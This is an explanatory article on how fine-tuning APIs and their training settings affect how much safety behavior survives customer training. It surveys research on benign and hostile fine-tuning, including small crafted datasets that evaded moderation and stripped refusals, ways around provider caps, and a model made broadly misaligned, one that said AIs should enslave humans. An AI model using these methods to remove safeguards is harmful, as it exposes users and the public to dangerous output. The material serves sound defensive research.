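# Fine-tuning API settings and how much safety behavior survives customer training

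## What happens to a model's safety behavior when a customer fine-tunes it?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Several companies that host large language models offer this as a service, called a fine-tuning API (application programming interface). The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the company trains the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the new model over the internet. The defining feature of a fine-tuning API is that the customer never holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Businesses use these services to fix a tone or an output format, to sort documents, or to avoid sending long instructions with every request.

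Models offered for fine-tuning have already had safety training, which teaches them, among other things, to refuse requests for help with crime or violence. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a customer's training can weaken this behavior, even when the data contain nothing harmful and the customer doesn't intend to weaken it. The size of the loss depends partly on training settings that the provider can control, so those settings could serve as a safeguard.

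### Where safety behavior comes from

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. At that point it will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a poison. Developers then train it to act as an assistant. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes how OpenAI did this with its InstructGPT model. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked its outputs. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then shifted the language model toward outputs that the second model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization, a later method, drops the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

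Developers can add refusals the same way, by including harmful requests in the training data and pairing each with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5% refusal examples often yields safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

The safety behavior of a recent model includes partial answers and redirections as well as refusals. A flat refusal works poorly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or from someone building a bomb. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that OpenAI therefore based GPT-5's reward on the content of its answers. Training penalizes answers that violate policy, more heavily for worse violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the firing circuit of a fireworks display, and GPT-5 withholds the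 electrical values, points to the relevant standards and offers to draft a checklist for the supplier.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

The most common kind of customer training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example contains a user's message and the answer the customer wants, often preceded by a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. The sample data in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* are for a chatbot that answers trivia questions correctly but mocks the person asking.

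Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives these answers a higher probability. The quantity it reduces is the loss, which for a single example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the wanted answer, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before it, and π with the subscript θ is the probability the model assigns with weights θ. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens that had low probability. The formula contains no term for requests outside the customer's dataset, so a model can reach a low loss on sarcastic trivia whether or not it still refuses to write malware.

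The training proceeds in steps. At each one the software takes some examples, computes their loss, and finds the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

The gradient *g* is an average over the examples in the step, and the batch size is the number of those examples. η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Common optimizers also rescale *g*, but the learning rate still controls the size of the update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A job with *N* examples, batch size *B* and *E* epochs takes roughly *N* × *E* / *B* steps, so halving the batch size doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier.

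Full fine-tuning applies this update to all of the model's weights. Many services use a method that takes fewer resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called the LoRA adapter. A language model's weights are arranged in large matrices. LoRA replaces a *d* × *k* matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, and training changes only *B* and *A* (*B* here is a matrix, not the batch size). The number *r* is the adapter rank. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. A low rank limits how varied the changes to the model can be, but not how large they can be. Google's customers choose an "adapter size", and according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a larger one lets the model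 learn more complex tasks but requires more data and longer training.

### One job from upload to deployed model

A worked example in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* shows how little a customer has to specify. The customer uploads a file of ten questions about the weather in American cities, each paired with the correct call to a weather program, and then specifies only that file and the starting model, GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's system sets the number of epochs to ten, the batch size to one, and the learning rate multiplier, which scales the service's own learning rate, to 1. The job runs for about 100 steps, finishes about 15 minutes after it is created, and returns the name of a new model that the customer can call like any other.

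The customer and the provider control different steps of a fine-tuning job. The customer alone chooses the training data, which must contain at least ten examples at both OpenAI and Microsoft. The provider may then inspect the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training starts. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails. Customers cannot change this threshold.

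The customer can then often propose values for some training settings, but the provider decides which settings the customer sees, along with their defaults and limits. The provider runs the training on its own machines with its own algorithm; Microsoft, for instance, uses LoRA. The customer can monitor the loss during training. The provider saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch, and at both companies the customer can choose from the last three.

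Some providers run a release test, a safety evaluation that the fine-tuned model must pass before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if the rate of harmful output is above an acceptable level. If the model passes, the provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, while the customer writes the system prompt and sends requests.

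The provider can therefore intervene at every stage except the writing of the examples. It could change the learning rate, add its own examples or reject the finished model, and the customer would have no technical way to undo this. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no such control over what others do with them.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Microsoft and Google still documented their own fine-tuning services in mid-2026, and Google's included the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash as a starting model.

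### The first finding

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the model's safeguards depended largely on training done before customers could fine-tune it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the effects of such training survive fine-tuning, using GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose weights are public. The harmless training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

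The researchers measured the harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. (Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved.) The test had 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the OpenAI and Meta policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted toward the rate.

After one epoch on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. Llama-2-7b-Chat started much lower but also got worse, and training on Dolly had a similar effect on both models. Because Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, a change of prompt cannot explain the rise. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama, and OpenAI let them change only the number of epochs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they had not chosen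 reckless settings. In a side experiment on Llama, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, which was an early sign that the settings matter.

These were 2023 models, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so outsiders can no longer rerun the hosted half of the study. Later research has found the same effect in other models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four further studies, from 2024 and 2025, on the loss of safety after training on benign samples. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field, ran their own experiments and again found that purely harmless examples can compromise safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that take sound as input,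 harmful response rates rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure is a worst case because the experimenters chose the harmless recordings closest to harmful content, which an ordinary customer has no reason to do.

### Harmless data, mixed data and hostile customers

A provider faces three situations that call for different defenses. In the first, the data contain no harmful content and the customer does not intend to weaken safety. In the second, the customer means well but the data include some harmful examples. A company might upload years of support chats without removing the abusive replies, or an archive of code with security holes. In the third, the customer means harm and builds the dataset to break the model's safeguards.

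In experiments, hostile fine-tuning has easily weakened models' safety behavior. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and its harmful response rate (again with GPT-4 as judge) rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's screening of training data at the time did not stop them. They then wrote ten examples with no toxic content, designed to make the model put obedience first. After ten epochs of training on these, the rate was 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried had flagged the examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning API carries nearly as much risk as an open one.

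The rest of this discussion focuses on harmless data and uses evidence from mixed data and deliberate attacks where it bears on a particular setting. Inspecting the data cannot help when the examples are harmless, because there is nothing to find. The customer is also unlikely to notice that the model has become less safe. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer that fine-tunes a model as an educational chatbot for high school students, relies too much on the model's original safety training, and takes no proper precautions. But such a customer isn't working against the provider, so a protective setting only has to cope with ordinary data rather than data designed to get around it.

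### Safety behavior beyond refusal

Remedies for lost safety can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that only look harmful. Over-refusal is also a failure, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero but is useless to customers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an earlier study that *RISA* discusses, found that a small number of safety demonstrations improved a model's safety, while too many led it to refuse safe prompts. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a shift in either direction, toward too little refusal or too much.

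Some damage shows up in neither measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior leads to unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

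Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, not just the content. Their dataset contained only insecure code, so the 20% figure does not estimate the effect of training on a company's code archive with the usual scattered flaws.

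The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Models that the same researchers trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. A model could therefore pass a release test made up only of harmful requests and still give dangerous advice to a user who merely mentions being bored.

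## Which training settings do fine-tuning services let customers change?

Customers control only a few settings in an ordinary supervised fine-tuning job. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference for programmers, lists batch size, a learning rate multiplier and the number of epochs, each of which the customer can set to a number or leave on "auto". Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three settings for Foundry, the company's AI development platform. Customers who train Google's Gemini models choose the number of epochs, a learning rate multiplier and the adapter size, but not the batch size. Google Cloud caps the adapter size at 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

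Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service and publishes a minimum, maximum and default for most settings. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* lists three settings for Amazon's own Nova text models: epochs, learning rate and warmup steps, during which the learning rate rises to its chosen value. Fireworks AI, which hosts models with public weights, publishes ranges for reinforcement fine-tuning settings. In this method, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score higher under the customer's scoring rule more likely.

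| Service and method | Customer can set | Stated limits | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised | Batch size, learning rate multiplier, epochs | None | Service chooses |
| Microsoft Foundry, supervised | Batch size, learning rate multiplier, epochs | None | "Auto" |
| Google Cloud, Gemini, supervised | Epochs, learning rate multiplier, adapter size | Adapter size up to 16 or 8, depending on the model | Multiplier 1; epochs depend on dataset size |
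| AWS Bedrock, Nova, supervised | Epochs; learning rate; warmup steps | 1–5; 0.000001–0.0001; 0–100 | 2; 0.00001; 10 |
| AWS Bedrock, Llama 3.1, supervised | Epochs; learning rate (batch size fixed at 1) | 1–10; 0.000005–0.1 | 5; 0.0001 |
| Fireworks AI, reinforcement | Epochs; learning rate; adapter rank | 1–10; 0.00001–0.0005; 4–128 | 1; 0.0001; 8 |

None of the lists of settings for supervised fine-tuning includes freezing layers, adding safety examples or penalizing movement away from the starting model. The provider decides whether to use these measures, and could adopt any of them without removing an option customers already have. Lowering the cap on epochs or the learning rate, by contrast, would remove options.

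OpenAI, Microsoft and Google let customers set a learning-rate multiplier, but their references do not state the base rate. Customers can therefore double the learning rate without knowing its value, and a researcher who finds that safety suffers above a certain rate can't tell whether these services' defaults are above or below it.

### How tight the limits are

How far customers can change training settings on Bedrock depends heavily on the model. The highest learning rate allowed is ten times the default for Nova and 1,000 times the default for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 limit rules out very little, and AWS describes that model's limit of ten epochs as adjustable. Anthropic's Claude 3 models had a much tighter upper limit, a learning rate multiplier of 2. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog, Claude 3 Haiku reached end of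 life on Bedrock in September 2026, so customers can no longer train it there.

The providers explain their defaults and limits in terms of quality, stability and memory use. AWS warns that a higher learning rate can make training unstable, and Google Cloud says it chose its defaults for the best output quality. Fireworks warns that too many epochs risk overfitting, where a model learns its examples so closely that it does worse on new inputs. It also warns that higher ranks need more memory. None of these explanations mentions refusals or harmful output. The limits may still protect safety, but the documentation doesn't indicate that the providers chose them for that purpose.

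A cap on the learning rate can also miss part of what determines the size of an update. LoRA implementations usually multiply the added matrix *BA* by a scaling factor, alpha divided by the rank *r*. In its documentation for SageMaker, a machine learning platform, AWS gives the size of the actual update as

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

Bedrock customers can't set alpha. Customers of Nova Forge, an AWS service for deeper changes to the Nova models, can choose values from 32 to 192, according to AWS's Nova Forge guide. With the learning rate and rank fixed, the size of the update can vary sixfold across that range.

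Limits on epochs have a similar gap because they apply to each job separately. Google Cloud lets customers run more supervised epochs on a Gemini model they have already tuned. To limit total training, a provider would have to count epochs across all the jobs that led to a model.

### Preference and reinforcement training

Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, comes with one more setting, beta. OpenAI describes beta as the weight of a penalty on differences between the model in training and a reference model. In direct preference optimization, the method OpenAI offers, the standard loss for one pair is

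$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $π_{ref}$ is the reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how much more the model favors the better answer over the worse one than the reference model does. For the loss to fall to about 0.05, β times the bracket must reach about 3. That requires a bracket of 6 when β is 0.5 and 300 when β is 0.01, so a low β pushes the model much further from where it started.

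Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends beta values from 0.01 to 0.5 and notes that a beta of 0 stops the model from learning. Lower values generally mean larger changes, but at 0 the loss is the same whatever the model does, so there is no gradient.

Beta may offer less protection than its description suggests. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* advises customers to run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, then start preference training from the resulting checkpoint. The reference model is then presumably that checkpoint, not the original safety-trained model. If supervised fine-tuning has already weakened refusals, a high beta would keep the model close to that weakened state.

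Reinforcement fine-tuning lets customers change more settings. OpenAI's reference lists seven, including how much computing power is used to explore possible answers and how much reasoning effort the model applies. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar service for Gemini 3.5 Flash that trains only LoRA adapters. Customers can set the batch size, which they can't do in Google's supervised jobs. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* also lists epochs, a learning rate multiplier and the number of answers the model generates per prompt.

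The customer's most important choice in this method is the scoring rule, which can be a text comparison, a program or a grade from another model. The scoring rule determines which behavior the training reinforces, while the learning rate and the number of epochs affect how much the model changes.

### Services that hand over more of the training

Some providers sell one service that lets customers change only a few training settings and another that lets them change more. In SageMaker's serverless version, AWS lets customers change a short list of reinforcement fine-tuning settings and presets the rest. Customers can change the full list in two other SageMaker products, Training Jobs and HyperPod. If AWS capped a setting in the serverless version to protect safety behavior, customers could therefore avoid the cap by switching to either of the other two.

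AWS's Nova Forge gives customers more control over training. They can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning, write their own training loop (the program that carries out the training steps), and start from early Nova checkpoints. AWS applies safety training only in the last stage of building a Nova model, so the earlier checkpoints have no trained refusals for a setting to preserve.

Nova Forge also offers data mixing, which adds Amazon's own training examples to the customer's. AWS says mixing helps preserve the model's general skills and "safety benefits". One of the categories of Amazon data, "rai" (responsible AI), covers safety and ethics. In AWS's example for the first generation of Nova text models, the customer's data make up half of the mix and the safety category is 1% of the other half, so safety examples are about 0.5% of the total. An example for the second generation, with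 images and video, has no separate safety category.

The customer sets these shares and can leave mixing out. AWS recommends training the finished Nova model without mixing for customers who care only about results on their own tasks. This is reasonable advice for task performance, but it means customers who think least about general behavior are also the least likely to add safety data.

On Tinker, the training service of the AI company Thinking Machines, customers make nearly all of these decisions themselves. The company's *RL Hyperparameters* explains how to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of attempts at each problem. Its *Tutorial 402* covers the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model during reinforcement training. The tutorial recommends the penalty mainly for stability and performance, since without it the model can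 learn to exploit flaws in the scoring rule. A provider might also want to impose a KL penalty for safety, but on Tinker the customer decides how strong it is.

### Checks on the data and the finished model

Microsoft's screening of training data and its release test cover the same four categories of harm, none of which is specifically about help with crime, whereas OpenAI's release test includes illicit advice. Microsoft keeps its thresholds separate from any content filter the customer has configured, and it stores only whether the model can be deployed. It doesn't charge for training if the customer's data or model fails. This description dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models Microsoft's customers could tune, so details may have changed.

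Microsoft also applies the test to unfinished models. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft creates a checkpoint that the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation. Without that evaluation, customers could easily avoid the release test by pausing a job.

In its sample failure message, Microsoft suggests only that customers review their training data and resubmit the job. A customer whose data is harmless has nothing to remove, but a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might produce a model that passes.

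AWS leaves more of the testing to the customer. Its Nova Forge guide includes benchmark tasks for checking whether a customized model still rejects harmful content, but the customer must decide whether the results are good enough. AWS says it uses a "robust adaptation method" to limit changes to the base model's safety, but doesn't explain how it works. It also moderates the model's responses during use. Approved customers can loosen this moderation for subjects such as weapons or profanity, while controls that protect children and privacy always stay on.

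Google's tuning guide describes an optional evaluation after training, for which the customer picks the measures. The sample code rates fluency. Google's description of reinforcement fine-tuning includes no step between a successful job and a deployed model. Google may run safety checks that it doesn't document, but customers can't plan for them.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and the move to other services

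OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It shut out new customers on May 7, 2026, then barred organizations that, as of July 2, had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working only until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. OpenAI will shut down the main ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) and their fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day will have it for about a week. OpenAI had already scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for October 23, 2026. In some cases, developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

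OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the withdrawal and doesn't connect it to the safety problems that researchers found. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one customer guessed that the reason was a shortage of computing power.

Among the remaining services, Bedrock and Gemini tuning offer only a few settings, while Nova Forge and Tinker let customers control much more of the training process. Customers who want more control now have several options, though the documentation doesn't show where OpenAI's former customers have gone.

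Some services also give customers the trained weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma. Google allows only LoRA for some models, such as Gemma 4, and only full fine-tuning for others, such as Qwen 3 8B. When a job ends, Google puts the trained model in the customer's storage, and the customer can deploy it elsewhere. Google's limits on method apply only to training on its service, so customers who hold the weights can train them again on their own machines, at any learning rate and for any number of epochs, with no release test at the end.

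## Why does training on harmless data weaken refusals?

Training on a customer's harmless examples can weaken refusals even though neither the examples nor the training loss covers harmful requests. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each suggests different settings for a provider. A lower learning rate or a shorter job should protect safety if it depends on how far the weights move. But if safety depends on the direction in which they move, training slowly on the wrong data could still do damage.

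### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested what happens to refusals when a model's weights change at random. They took four chat models with public weights (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), picked a random direction *d*, and tested the models that lie along it:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta + \alpha d$$

Here α sets the distance from the starting weights θ. The researchers scaled *d* to the size of the weights in each layer, so an α of 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

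The models refused as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the starting values, but refusals collapsed almost immediately beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold the "safety basin". Scores on math, history and policy questions were highest at the starting weights and declined gradually with distance. A model can therefore leave the basin and still do its ordinary work well.

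In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast when they added random noise to a model's weights. At a noise level of 0.004, safety had vanished, while scores for following ordinary instructions were falling only slowly. They also found that models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to have higher harmful response rates. This correlation fits the basin explanation, but it doesn't prove that distance is the cause, because a high learning rate or a small batch also makes training less stable.

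If this explanation is right, any setting that keeps the weights close to their starting values should help preserve refusals. Such settings include a lower learning rate, fewer training steps, and a penalty for moving far from those values. Kim and colleagues explain the results of their sweep of settings this way.

The main weakness of the basin evidence is that customers don't train in random directions. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes. They also traced two real training runs on Llama 2. Training on 100 harmful examples moved the model out of the basin over five epochs, but mixing in 100 safe examples kept it inside. Both runs included harmful data, so they don't show whether harmless data would move a model out of the basin.

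Peng and colleagues also turned the basin's average depth into a score that a provider could compute before any customer fine-tunes the model. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna and stayed slightly safer after training on ten harmful examples, with a harmful response rate of 85.2% compared with Vicuna's 89.2%. A four-point gap between two models is weak evidence that the score can predict risk.

### The first few words of an answer

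A second group of experiments looked at the model's output instead of its weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version of Llama 2 without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of its responses that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained model the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully about half the time. The two versions' next-token probabilities along harmful answers also differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

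Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start them with harmful text. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes the text that would follow such an opening.

Harmless data could also disturb these openings. Chat models tend to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a customer's examples often go straight to the answer. Such direct starts are improbable under the original model, so training changes its predictions for the opening tokens a lot. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disrupt refusals, which depend on the same opening tokens.

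The timing of the damage supports this explanation. Researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarizing conversations. The model's harmful response rate started at 1.5%.

| Training task | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 22.1% | 25.5% |

If most of the harm comes in the first ten steps, capping epochs would do little. A longer learning-rate warmup should help more, as should the training loss Qi and colleagues designed, which penalizes changes to a response's opening tokens. But they offer the link to harmless data as a hypothesis, and the timing alone can't confirm it, because early gradients are large and the weights may make much of their total movement in those first steps anyway.

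A provider could also deepen a model's safety training before customers fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The model then lost less of its safety in later training on harmless data, though deliberately harmful data could still break its safety behavior.

These measurements come from Llama 2 and Gemma models of 2024 or earlier. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 work as support. A model like GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give partial answers as well as refusals, may depend less on a stock opening.

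### Forgetting and elasticity

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning services, treating safety training as the model's first task and the customer's data as its second. The provider can then use the usual remedies for forgetting, such as replaying safety examples or penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

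Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, add a claim about where a model goes when it forgets. They argue that further training pulls it back toward its pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose that a model has learned from a large pre-training dataset of size |*D*₁| and a small safety dataset of size |*D*₂|. A little new data then worsens its fit to both, by amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂ that are inversely proportional to the sizes:

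$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \propto |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If the pre-training data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, further training worsens the model's fit to the safety data on the order of 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end. The soft spring, which represents the safety data, stretches more.

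They trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster before the decline leveled off. The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. If this pattern holds at larger scales, providers' models could lose safety even faster, because they are far larger than the ones tested. Yet Peng and colleagues found that larger models have wider safety basins, which suggests they keep their safety better. The first test used unsafe examples and the second used random changes to model weights, and neither measured how harmless customer data affects models of different sizes.

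Using unsafe examples also limits what the experiments can explain. They show that a model returns quickly to its old behavior when training pushes it in that direction, which harmless data doesn't do.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a safety-trained model before and after training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, converting each layer's activity into the words it favored as the start of an answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. When they copied activity between the two versions, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

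The model still had the information it needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues cut the harmful response rate by 50% by starting answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase, without changing any weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. These results fit well with shallow alignment. They also suggest that mixing in safety data could work with few examples, because the model would only have to relearn to refuse what it already recognizes as harmful.

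### Some harmless datasets do more damage than others

None of these accounts explains why harmless datasets differ so much in their effects. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on three instruction datasets, Dolly, Alpaca and Orca. Measured by counting refusal phrases, the harmful response rate was 15.96% after Dolly and 18.46% after Alpaca, but 0% after about 15,000 Orca examples and 0.19% after 50,000. The Orca models also scored better on ordinary instructions than the Dolly model, so a failure to learn does not explain their safety. Orca was slightly more similar to a set of safety examples than the other datasets, but Kim and colleagues considered the similarity too low to explain the result.

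*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* attributes weaker refusals to the direction in which harmless training moves a model's weights. The researchers trained a copy of each model on 3,000 unsafe examples and called the resulting change in its weights the "danger" direction. They trained another copy to prefer safe answers to get a "safety" direction. Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and tracked how its weights moved along both directions. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the weights drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction.

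Some of this drift may have little to do with danger. The researchers produced the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction with direct preference optimization, so the changes from harmless supervised fine-tuning might resemble the danger direction simply because both come from the same method.

Their test of individual examples is more convincing. For each harmless example *z*, they computed the change that one training step would make to each weight matrix *m*, scaled that change to length 1, and compared it with the two directions:

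$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left(\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert}, \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} \right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert}, \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle\right)$$

The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree, so an example scores high if it moves the weights toward danger and away from safety. The researchers ranked the examples in Dolly by score and took five sets of 1,000, from riskiest to safest. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each set with the same settings. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to measure harmful response rates, which were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%, in the same order. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the sets correctly for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, so a provider might be able to score data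 with less compute by using a small model.

Guo and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, harmless examples whose gradients conflicted little, and a random set of harmless examples. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, in some cases raising the harmful response rate from near zero to as much as 85.7% after 100 examples. They conclude that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary for safety to collapse.

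How conflict is measured may partly explain the disagreement. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested two earlier gradient-based rankings and found that they predicted harm poorly. Training Qwen3-8B on the Dolly examples that one of them ranked riskiest produced a harmful response rate of only 3.45%, the lowest of the five sets. Guo and colleagues' result may therefore show that their ranking missed what makes an example risky, rather than that all harmless examples are alike.

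### Distance or direction?

A rough calculation suggests that training changes the weights in directions that damage safety far more than random changes of the same size. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and the AdamW optimizer, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so ten steps would move a weight by roughly 0.0002 at most. Kim and colleagues needed random noise of 0.004, about 20 times as much, to remove safety entirely. Ten steps on harmless data caused only a partial loss, but six steps on harmful data at the same learning rate raised the harmful response rate to 87.9%.

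Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason. They assume that safety is sensitive to only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. A random change would almost entirely miss these directions, and the first updates on an unrelated task may miss them too. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path toward the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time *t*, and the harm grows with the square of that movement:

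$$\text{harm} \gtrsim \lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Here λ is how sharply safety responds to movement in the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the customer's task bends the training path toward them. If harm follows this bound, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. The result applies only to early training on tasks that meet the theory's conditions. Because γ depends on the task, the theory is consistent with datasets like Orca doing almost no damage.

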